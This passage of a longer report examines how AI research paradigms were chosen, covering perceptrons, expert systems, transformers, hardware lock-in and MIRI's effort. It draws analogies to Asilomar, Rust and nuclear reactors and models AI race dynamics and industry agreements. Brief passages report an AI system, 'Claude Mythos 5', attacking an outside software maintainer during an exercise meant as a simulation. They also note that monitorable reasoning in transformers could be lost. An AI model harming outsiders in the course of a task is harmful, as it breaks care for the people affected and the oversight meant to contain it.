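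The perceptron was an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. His Mark I machine had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, and motors turned the dials that set the weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights can compute.

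A small example shows the kind of limit they meant. Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it should fire when exactly one input is 1. Then $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each exceed θ, and θ can't be negative, because the unit has to stay silent when both inputs are 0. It follows that

$w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta$

so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. A network with a second layer can compute this function easily, but in 1969 nobody had a good general way to train one.

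Research on neural networks shrank for more than a decade, and people usually blame Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, still repeats this account. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found a more complicated history, in which the field was already in crisis by the mid-1960s. The book's proofs covered only single-layer networks, and Rosenblatt's colleague H. D. Block replied in 1970 that networks with more layers were still mostly unexplored. But readers took the book as a verdict on the whole approach, partly because the rival approach, symbolic AI, was by then well established. Symbolic AI had the support of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and its researchers had far better access to digital computers. Those computers executed one instruction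 at a time, which suited symbolic programs better than networks of units working in parallel.

Very few people controlled AI funding. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that, by some accounts, ARPA spent more on AI than everyone else combined. ARPA gave most of the money to MIT and Stanford without a formal competition. Papert later complained in *One AI or Many?* that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale. He had a point, since he and Minsky could not have closed down a field without a funder and a rival programme ready to replace it.

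Olazaran goes further and treats technical superiority as a result of how a controversy ends, so it can't explain why one side won. This seems too strong, because the limits and the lack of a training method were real regardless of who had ARPA's money. Institutions mattered because they turned a narrow proof into a general verdict against neural networks and kept that verdict in place. By 1983, a leading textbook was dismissing neural networks in two sentences.

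Neural network research survived in engineering and psychology departments, mostly outside the elite AI laboratories. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to compute how each weight in a many-layered network affects its error. Olazaran estimates that reopening the question of neural networks took about twenty years.

### Expert systems

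Symbolic AI had its commercial success in the 1980s with expert systems, which kept their rules in a separate, readable list. They were easier to correct than nearly all neural networks have been. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how engineers built these systems by interviewing an expert, writing candidate rules and running them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they followed the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the expert what to change.

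Companies bought expert systems to save money on human experts, and the systems' readable rules were mainly a convenience for the builders. The best-known system, XCON, started with 480 rules for turning orders from customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into working computer configurations. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989, it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total was about $6 million a year, which DEC could easily justify. Most companies had smaller savings to cover the cost of maintenance, and they couldn't find the specialists they needed.

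The systems were also brittle, meaning they were unreliable on cases at the edge of what their rules covered. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted that explicit rules made programs easier to reorganize and debug, but that the rules often didn't specify the limits of their knowledge. A doctor could read every rule in a diagnostic system and still not know which patients it was unsuitable for. The market collapsed at the end of the decade, but rule-based processing survived as an ordinary feature of databases and business software.

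This is the closest AI has come to a dominant paradigm that people could inspect and redirect. It still lost, because it was expensive to maintain and could do too little.

### Deep learning and the transformer

Statistical methods replaced hand-written rules in speech and language before neural networks did. *Between the Booms*, also by Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, describes an IBM group's system that by 1984 could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. The system learned the probabilities of word sequences from text and didn't try to encode what sentences mean.

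The field could have kept more of its ability to explain results. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, calculate probabilities through links between named causes and effects, so the chain of links that produced a conclusion could also explain it. The weights in most later systems don't correspond to particular pieces of knowledge, but researchers adopted those systems because they performed better.

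The decisive change came in 2012, when Hinton and two students entered AlexNet, a deep network, in a public contest to label photographs. AlexNet's five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. After seeing the scores, thousands of computer vision researchers individually chose to switch to deep learning, and within a few years nearly the whole field had moved.

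Transformers then replaced recurrent networks for language, largely because they were faster to train. A recurrent network computes its internal state $h_t$ at each token from the state before it:

$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$

A recurrent network reads a passage one token at a time, so training on 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in order. A transformer in training can process every position at once because it already has the whole passage, and this is the kind of work that graphics processing units (GPUs) do best. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, reported that its smaller model scored 27.3 on a standard test of English-to-German translation. One of the company's recurrent systems had scored 24.6 after about seven times as much training computation.

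Researchers chose the transformer for its speed and accuracy. Because it carries no state from token to token, it has to write down long chains of reasoning, so they also ended up with the design whose reasoning people can most easily monitor. They got this advantage without meaning to, and developers can lose it just as casually by adding recurrence back.

### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

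Two well-known essays explain this history differently, and they have different implications for anyone who wants to choose a paradigm deliberately.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning overtakes it. He gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game.

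A simple model makes the argument more exact. Suppose a design with built-in knowledge starts with an advantage A and gains $b_k$ points for each tenfold increase in compute C, while a learning design gains $b_l$. Learning overtakes it once

$\log_{10} C > \frac{A}{b_l - b_k}$

If the advantage is 20 points and the gains are 5 and 10, that happens after a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which would take between six and seven years at fourfold growth a year.

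This counts against any design that improves more slowly with compute, but not against every design that needs more compute. If an aimable design needs k times the compute at every scale, its score rises just as steeply and stays a fixed distance behind. Guide Labs reported a roughly constant penalty of this kind for its concept bottleneck. Sutton's examples also count against some aimable designs more than others. People would have to write the rules of an expert system or the safety specification for a power grid, and he considers the contents of minds and the world too complex to build in by hand. LawZero's Predictor would learn from data, so it is much closer to what he recommends.

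In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton judges methods only by what they can do. He gives no reason to expect that the methods that perform best will also be easy to aim.

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Most components of deep learning existed decades before it succeeded. The ordinary processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. GPUs, which engineers had developed for graphics and video games, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

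Hooker expects leaving mainstream methods to become harder as chips become more specialized. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to produce, typically costs $30–80 million, and is profitable only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore prefer to support methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, which were designed to improve how image models handle rotation and the relation of parts to wholes, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that engineers may similarly keep improving chips for transformers while neglecting alternatives such as text diffusion models.

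Some of the apparent alignment tax may come from the hardware. Hooker reported that chips and software in 2020 mostly couldn't take advantage of missing connections scattered through a network, though some designs that could had begun to appear. Weight-sparse transformers have missing connections of this kind, so chips that support them might narrow the gap between them and ordinary transformers.

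If Sutton is right, a field can choose among methods that scale but will before long have to abandon any that don't. If Hooker is right, the field has more choice, and a funder could change which method it adopts by paying for chips and software. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers should write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which also helps create a market for it.

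The history partly supports both arguments. The hardware lottery explains well why neural networks took so long to succeed. It explains less well why symbolic AI failed, because in the 1980s companies sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run LISP, symbolic AI's main programming language. Cheaper general-purpose machines soon overtook them, and the expert systems that moved to those machines were still brittle. Good hardware can help a method succeed, but probably only if the method can scale.

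### MIRI's attempt

MIRI made the clearest attempt to choose an AI paradigm for aimability. Its 2018 search for a replacement for gradient descent grew out of work that Benya Fallenstein had begun about three years earlier and ideas from Yudkowsky and Soares. Its researchers also looked for parts of thinking that could be transparent without a return to old symbolic AI, and experimented with alignment problems that nobody had yet tried on a computer. They did much of the work in Haskell, a programming language popular with logicians. MIRI thought good engineers could now speed up the research, which had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

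Through the programme, MIRI hoped to understand alignable optimization well enough to pass that understanding on to whoever built advanced AI. It did not aim to compete with machine learning on efficiency. MIRI said it was doing research, not outreach, and wasn't trying to shift the rest of the field. It therefore had a plan for finding a better paradigm, but only a vague plan for getting anyone to use it.

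MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private. One reason was that publishing could help the wrong technology, which it illustrated with two examples. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". It makes errors visible and doesn't speed anything up, so it would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to developing the machine learning that sorts pictures of cats, although it can't sort them by itself. MIRI couldn't tell which kind of result it would get. It also found that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about publication. It expected privacy to make it substantially harder to recruit, raise funds and get outside criticism, and accepted this.

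In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling the work back. In a fuller report on the failure, Soares left open three explanations: MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought the work was going too slowly to finish before somebody built artificial general intelligence. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the research, and the rest looked for new directions. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in total that year, including the cost of relocating staff during the pandemic.

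Somebody should try again if MIRI carried out a good idea badly, but not if the theory was wrong. The technical work was private, so outsiders couldn't tell which had happened, and the field could learn little from the failure about how to choose its methods.

MIRI later gave up on changing the paradigm in time. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by chief executive Malo Bourgon, explains that in 2023 the institute began to put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

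### Do communities get to choose?

Some safety researchers within mainstream machine learning think efforts like MIRI's misunderstand how fields work. In their view, a research community must adopt the paradigm that solves its problems, even if it would prefer another. They point to computer vision, where many able researchers spent the 1980s treating sight as a problem in applied mathematics. Mathematical methods have many attractive properties, but learning from data eventually solved the problem where they had not.

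This claim fits deep learning after 2012 well, but it fits the two decades before 1986 badly, when the leading laboratories neglected an approach that later worked and favoured one that mostly didn't. It is more accurate over the long run, once there is a public test and enough computing power to show which method is better. Until then, funders and senior researchers have a good deal of influence over the choice.

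A research community's choice of methods also depends on what it counts as working. The same researchers stress that machine learning advances by improving scores on well-defined tests, so a trusted test of aimability could change what the field rewards. Molecular biologists made a similar change in the 1970s, when they added a safety requirement to the definition of an acceptable experiment.

### Weakened bacteria after Asilomar

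In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume.

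They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Besides sealed laboratories, they wanted bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules for the research it funded. For one class of riskier experiments, the rules allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to be able to maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory's special conditions. A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would leave about ten survivors.

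Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama developed a strain, χ1776, that met the requirement. It couldn't build its cell wall without a chemical that the human gut doesn't supply, and bile salts killed it. It grew slowly and was awkward to work with, but researchers used it because NIH could withdraw their grants. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, destroyed rat insulin gene clones it had made with a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then repeated the work with an approved one.

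NIH began to relax the restrictions in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared, and most laboratories went back to sturdier strains. The biologists had shown that a field could accept worse tools for a few years, but they did not have to do so for decades, or after companies had invested billions in the alternative.

### Memory-safe programming languages

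A program written in C or C++ can accidentally read or write beyond the memory set aside for a piece of data, or use memory after releasing it. Attackers exploit such mistakes to take over computers. Memory-safe languages prevent nearly all of them. Many, such as Java, do this partly by running software that cleans up memory while the program runs. This can cause pauses, so programmers kept using C and C++ for operating systems. Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, does most of the checking before the program runs.

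Rust, the safer language, is less convenient because its compiler rejects some programs that would have worked and programmers have to learn its rules. In a Google survey, about two thirds of developers felt able to contribute to a Rust project within two months. The loss of speed is usually small. When Google added some similar checks to existing C++ code in its data centres, the code ran 0.3% slower on average.

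Google started writing much of the new code for its Android phone software in memory-safe languages such as Rust and left most of the old code alone. This helped more than one might expect because most vulnerabilities are in recent code, as programmers find and fix the faults in old code over time. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, and in November 2025 Google reported that their share had fallen below 20% for the first time. It had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release. The historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines. Changes written in Rust also spent 25% less time in review, and engineers undid them about a quarter as often.

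The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the Rust code is newer and different programmers may have written it. But the difference is more than a thousandfold, so it would still be large even if these factors explained much of it. In this case the safety tax seems to have become negative, and some alignment researchers hope the same will happen in their field.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power shows how an early choice can become fixed even when its original purpose no longer applies. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry heat away and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Admiral Hyman Rickover chose this type for the US Navy's first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which needed a compact reactor quickly and first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover's organisation also oversaw the first full-scale American civilian plant, which used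 the same type of reactor and opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

Electricity companies, unlike the US Navy, don't need reactors that fit inside a submarine. Britain and France had developed gas-cooled graphite reactors, and Canada used heavy water. But American manufacturers had the Navy's experience and factories, and in the mid-1960s they sold light-water plants at fixed prices that lost them hundreds of millions of dollars but won the market. France switched to light water in 1969. More than four fifths of the world's operating power reactors are now light-water reactors. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the early naval investment largely explains this dominance, and that another type might have been better with the same support, a case of what economists call lock-in.

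The choice affected safety. Just after shutdown, a reactor produces about 6% of its full heat, which for a large plant is around 200 megawatts. Most light-water plants rely on pumps to remove this heat, and the cores at Three Mile Island and Fukushima melted when cooling failed. Some gas-cooled designs can shed it without pumps. Still, nobody can say the world would have been safer with another type. The Windscale fire of 1957 and the Chernobyl disaster both happened in graphite reactors, and engineers would presumably have found new faults in any design they built by the hundred.

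### Whether AI shares the conditions

The safer choice succeeded in biology and programming partly because people could measure what they wanted, by counting surviving bacteria or memory errors. AI researchers have no agreed way to count wrong goals. They can calculate opaque serial depth before training, but it measures how much reasoning might be hidden and is little help in determining what the system pursues. Standard tests for wrong goals, similar to the CoinRun experiment, would be closer to what a funder needs.

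The safer tools were also similar to what people already used. Curtiss's strain was a weakened version of the usual laboratory bacterium, and programmers can add Rust to a C++ project one component at a time. Some AI proposals also stay close to current practice. A company can put a proof checker or a LawZero guardrail around its existing model, or choose not to add recurrence to the next one. Replacing gradient descent would be a much larger change.

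The extra compute required varies just as widely. Readable reasoning may increase compute by a factor of two to ten, according to a rough estimate from looped transformers, while weight-sparse networks increase it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. No research field in this section accepted a penalty anywhere near 100-fold for safety.

The biggest difference between AI and 1970s biology is who can require safer methods. NIH paid for much of the research it regulated, and there was little competing commercial work. No public funder has that much power over the companies that train leading AI systems. Google could change Android's programming language because it controlled the code, and it had reason to because it suffered when attackers broke in. AI companies control their own designs too, and could act as Google did where the harm falls on them or their customers. But much of the harm from a badly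 aimed system could fall on outsiders, as it did on the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked.

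## Race, market and lock-in pressures, and ways to counter them

The managers of an AI company could believe that a different design is easier to aim and still refuse to build it. If the new design needs more computing power, rivals who keep the standard one will probably reach each new level of capability first. Customers can judge how well a product performs more easily than whether it pursues the right goals. The company also already has chips, software and expertise that suit the standard design.

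### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

$c - s$

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that gave up some performance for a more aimable design would be choosing a higher s.

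Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6, and its rival has a capability of 0.4 and takes no safety precautions. The rival scores 0.4 (capability minus safety), so the leader can have a safety level of at most 0.2 without falling behind, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If both teams took complete precautions, the leader would still win, with a score of −0.4 against −0.6, and there would be no disaster. But the rival could then overtake it by cutting its safety level by slightly more than 0.2.

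Whether the rival goes that far depends on how much it minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins. If the teams know one another's capabilities and the top two are Δ apart, the winner's safety level is

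$s_{\text{top}} = \min\left(\frac{\Delta}{e},\ 1\right)$

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The rival could still win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.2, but that win would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the rival, so it has no reason to lower its safety.

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw the capabilities of n teams at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race. When μ is small, a team can overtake a more capable one by taking more risk. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level, and the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know.

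| What each team knows | Chance of disaster below the threshold | Chance of disaster at or above it | Threshold for μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | $1-\frac{\mu}{en}$ | $0$ | $en$ |
| Only its own capability | $1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)}$ | $\frac{(en-e+1)^n}{(n+1)\mu^n}$ | $en-e+1$ |
| Every team's capability | $1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$ | $1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}+\frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n}$ | $e$ |

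The next table applies these formulas to two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, then changes one number at a time.

| Case | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ of 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes a disaster less likely. More teams usually make it more likely, although the effect reverses if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close, which can happen even when both are strong.

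Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ, since the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion is to direct research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks, "prioritising some technological paths over others". Suppose a new design halved the capability a team gives up for each unit of safety. Scores would then be c − s/2, which ranks the teams in the same order as 2c − s, so this is equivalent to doubling μ. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk falls from 67% to 42%. This is a good argument for developing aimable designs, because the risk falls even if the teams care only about winning. But a design that offered more safety while requiring teams to give up the same capability per unit would leave the race as it was.

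### Later models of the race

Real races involve luck, and the better team doesn't always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the earlier model by giving each side a chance of winning. If k is capability minus safety, side i beats side j with probability

$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$

where m is how decisive a small lead is. (The e here is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) Take the team with a capability of 0.6 again, and suppose it chooses complete safety while its rival, at 0.4, takes no precautions. If m is 1, the safe team still wins 31% of the time. If m is 10, it wins about once in 3,000 races.

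More decisive races are usually more dangerous. The model also qualifies the earlier result about information. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Overestimating a rival can be dangerous too. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

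People seem to respond to their position in a race as well as to the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were falling behind.

Companies can also change speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that do this while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each company would rather wait than lose everything. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

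Holding back together is more profitable than racing together if

$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$

where λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both race. For example, if racing raises profits by 4% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, holding back pays once the risk exceeds 2% a year. The companies may go on racing even so, because each expects the other to.

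Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a company with hidden capabilities can build a lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowledge mostly made things worse. Teams in that model chose a safety level only once, so they couldn't use what they learned to respond to a rival who cheated.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivalry speeds companies up. The paper models three companies progressing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe if the companies race, and 69 months with a 6% chance if they follow a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

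Gan adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, which is about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A company slows down only if another month of delay lowers this total by enough. With N companies, the reduction it requires is

$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's numbers, this is about 0.083, which would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe by only about two percentage points. A common rule requires only r, which is 0.0025, because it counts the harm to all three companies and doesn't change who wins. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize.

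If one company slows to the common pace by itself, its rivals only cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve.

These numbers are illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points.

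The same model gives a rough idea of what a company risks by switching to a less efficient design alone. If it arrives d months after two equally fast rivals, its chance of winning the market is

$\frac{1}{1 + 2e^{\kappa d}}$

with κ = 0.075. At fourfold yearly growth in effective compute, a design that needs twice the compute arrives six months late, and the chance falls from 33% to 24%. A tenfold penalty lowers it to 10%, and a hundredfold penalty to about 2%. A company might accept the first of these if customers valued the safer product, but it would need a very unusual board to accept the last.

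### When the payments fall due

The pressure to skimp on safety may also change as AI improves. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, plots how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. If C is the total investment in capability so far and S(C) is the total investment in safety needed by that point, the safety tax, his term for the alignment tax, is

$\text{tax}(C) = \frac{S(C)}{C}$

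Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, rise to a peak and settle at some lower level, because most technologies have two kinds of problems. Some have a solution that people can keep using with little effort. For example, engineers can correct errors in a noisy signal with the same kinds of code however many messages they send. Other problems keep growing, as in computer security, where each improvement to the underlying systems gives attackers something new to attack.

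The table shows an invented example in researcher-years.

| Stage | Capability investment so far | Safety investment needed | Tax | Safety investment at a steady 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Late | 100,000 | 6,000 | 6% | 10,000 |

A developer that always spent 10% on safety would do more than enough safety work in the early and late stages, but only a fifth of what it needed in the middle. It would have to do extra safety research beforehand or pause to catch up. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the safety tax's peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the tax stays afterwards.

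*AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) places the peak of the safety tax in the period when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as clever as people have fewer ways to cause an existential catastrophe. Much more advanced systems would come after a lot of alignment research, when people may know how to build minds that reason safely by construction. In between, AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability is easier to measure. The paper therefore recommends starting the political groundwork for high safety spending before the peak.

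He isn't very confident in this picture. A commenter, Will Aldred, put the chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at only 30% or 40%. If safety research depends on that competence, the tax may not fall when Cotton-Barratt expects it to.

Work on a new architecture has to start early, since nobody could develop and test one during a sudden peak. But starting early is also risky, because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, a paradigm change may make earlier investment less relevant. A developer could spend years making one design aimable before the field moves to another.

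### Lock-in

A technology often becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows that chance events can then lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily the best. The economic history article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. A railway benefits more from a gauge when more of its connecting lines use the same one.

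In a simple version, a design is worth

$a + rn$

to a new user, where a is its own merit, n is the number of people already using it, and r is how much each of them adds. Suppose an aimable design has a merit of 120 but no users, while the transformer has a merit of 100 and 1,000 users, who add 0.1 each. The next user gets 200 from the transformer and 120 from the aimable design. If those 1,000 people all used the aimable design instead, it would be worth 220 to the next user, but nobody gains by going first. A funder would have to pay the first newcomer at least 80 to choose it, and about 32,000 in total before 800 newcomers had joined and the designs were level.

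Arthur found that standard taxes and subsidies don't easily undo this kind of lock-in. Expectations can make it worse, because people avoid a technology they expect others to avoid. This suggests that a credible promise by several large companies to adopt a design could be more effective than a subsidy to one of them.

Transformers benefit from these returns because manufacturers design chips to suit them and engineers keep improving the software for those chips, now with help from the models. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), OpenAI revealed in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had helped optimise the Nvidia chips it runs on. One of its changes made the system generate text more than 20% faster. That change alone would have erased the advantage of a rival design that had been 20% more efficient.

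Training data is easier to reuse, since any design that learns from text can train on the same books. But some aimable designs need more than text. Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion tokens with concepts, and LawZero wants to rewrite its data to separate facts from claims. Developers have also built many practice tasks for language-model agents, but these would be of little use for a robot planner like LeCun's.

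Engineers' existing skills may be less of a barrier to switching architectures than they used to be. Engineers who have spent their careers on transformers know many small tricks for training them, and would have to learn new ones for a different design. But Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic argued in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing most of the code the company adds to its codebase. Coding agents could make switching easier by rewriting training software for an unfamiliar design, but they can't supply years of experience with how that design fails at scale.

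Lock-in sometimes helps aimability by discouraging developers from replacing the standard transformer with a design whose reasoning nobody can read. It offers little protection against looped transformers, though, because they run ordinary transformer layers on the same chips.

### Reserving expensive systems for dangerous tasks

A company may be able to afford a very expensive system if it rarely uses it. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposes keeping costly, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If a fraction f of the work goes to a system that costs k times as much to run, the average cost compared with using the ordinary system for everything is

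$1 + f(k-1)$

If one task in a thousand costs a hundred times as much as the others, the average cost per task rises by about 10%, to 1.099 times the ordinary cost. The extra money could pay for more checking of each action, or for a different, more heavily tested model built to be transparent.

Companies already let only a few employees move money out of the bank account, and everyone else has to send them a request. Gooen suggests designing AI work in the same way, so that critical decisions take up only a small part of the computation. Governments might eventually require approved agents for the most sensitive steps in developing new AI. A comment under the post gives a production database for US nuclear weapons programmes as an example of a task that justifies the extra expense.

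But someone has to recognise such tasks in advance. The exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked an outsider was meant to be a simulation, so a company might well have classed it as safe. A company could send more tasks to the expensive system as a precaution, but if that system costs a hundred times as much per task, sending it just 5% of tasks makes the average cost nearly six times that of using the cheap system alone. Limiting what the cheap system can reach is therefore at least as important as sorting the tasks well.

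The formula also leaves out the cost of development. A company that uses an aimable design for one task in a thousand still has to pay for all of its training. The dangerous tasks, such as repairing a power grid's software, are often difficult, so the aimable design has to be capable enough to do them, and weight-sparse transformers are far from that level.

### Agreements between developers

If all the leading companies accepted the same penalty, none would fall behind the others. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier AI published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers. The signatories worried that AI systems would speed up AI development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical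 and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

The letter's signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wanted the option to slow down later, but the letter didn't ask anyone to do so yet. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures. Nolan explains that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want neutral rules and a way to verify that everyone follows them.

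OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had come to light a week earlier. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies would need a shared scare of this kind to move from racing to restraint.

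A weak agreement did follow on September 29, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Gan's account, it calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It is voluntary and has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

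None of the four measures sets rules for how companies build their models or how fast they develop them. Audits could still lead to more safety work, but in Gan's model, if all three companies spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the chance falls to 4.1%.

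An agreement on architecture would have some advantages over one on speed. Companies could, for instance, agree not to use latent reasoning and report the opaque serial depth of their models so that others could check. But each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and outsiders can't easily inspect an unpublished model. Companies that meet to set technical standards may also attract antitrust scrutiny, although Gan thinks regulators could distinguish safety standards from agreements on prices or output.

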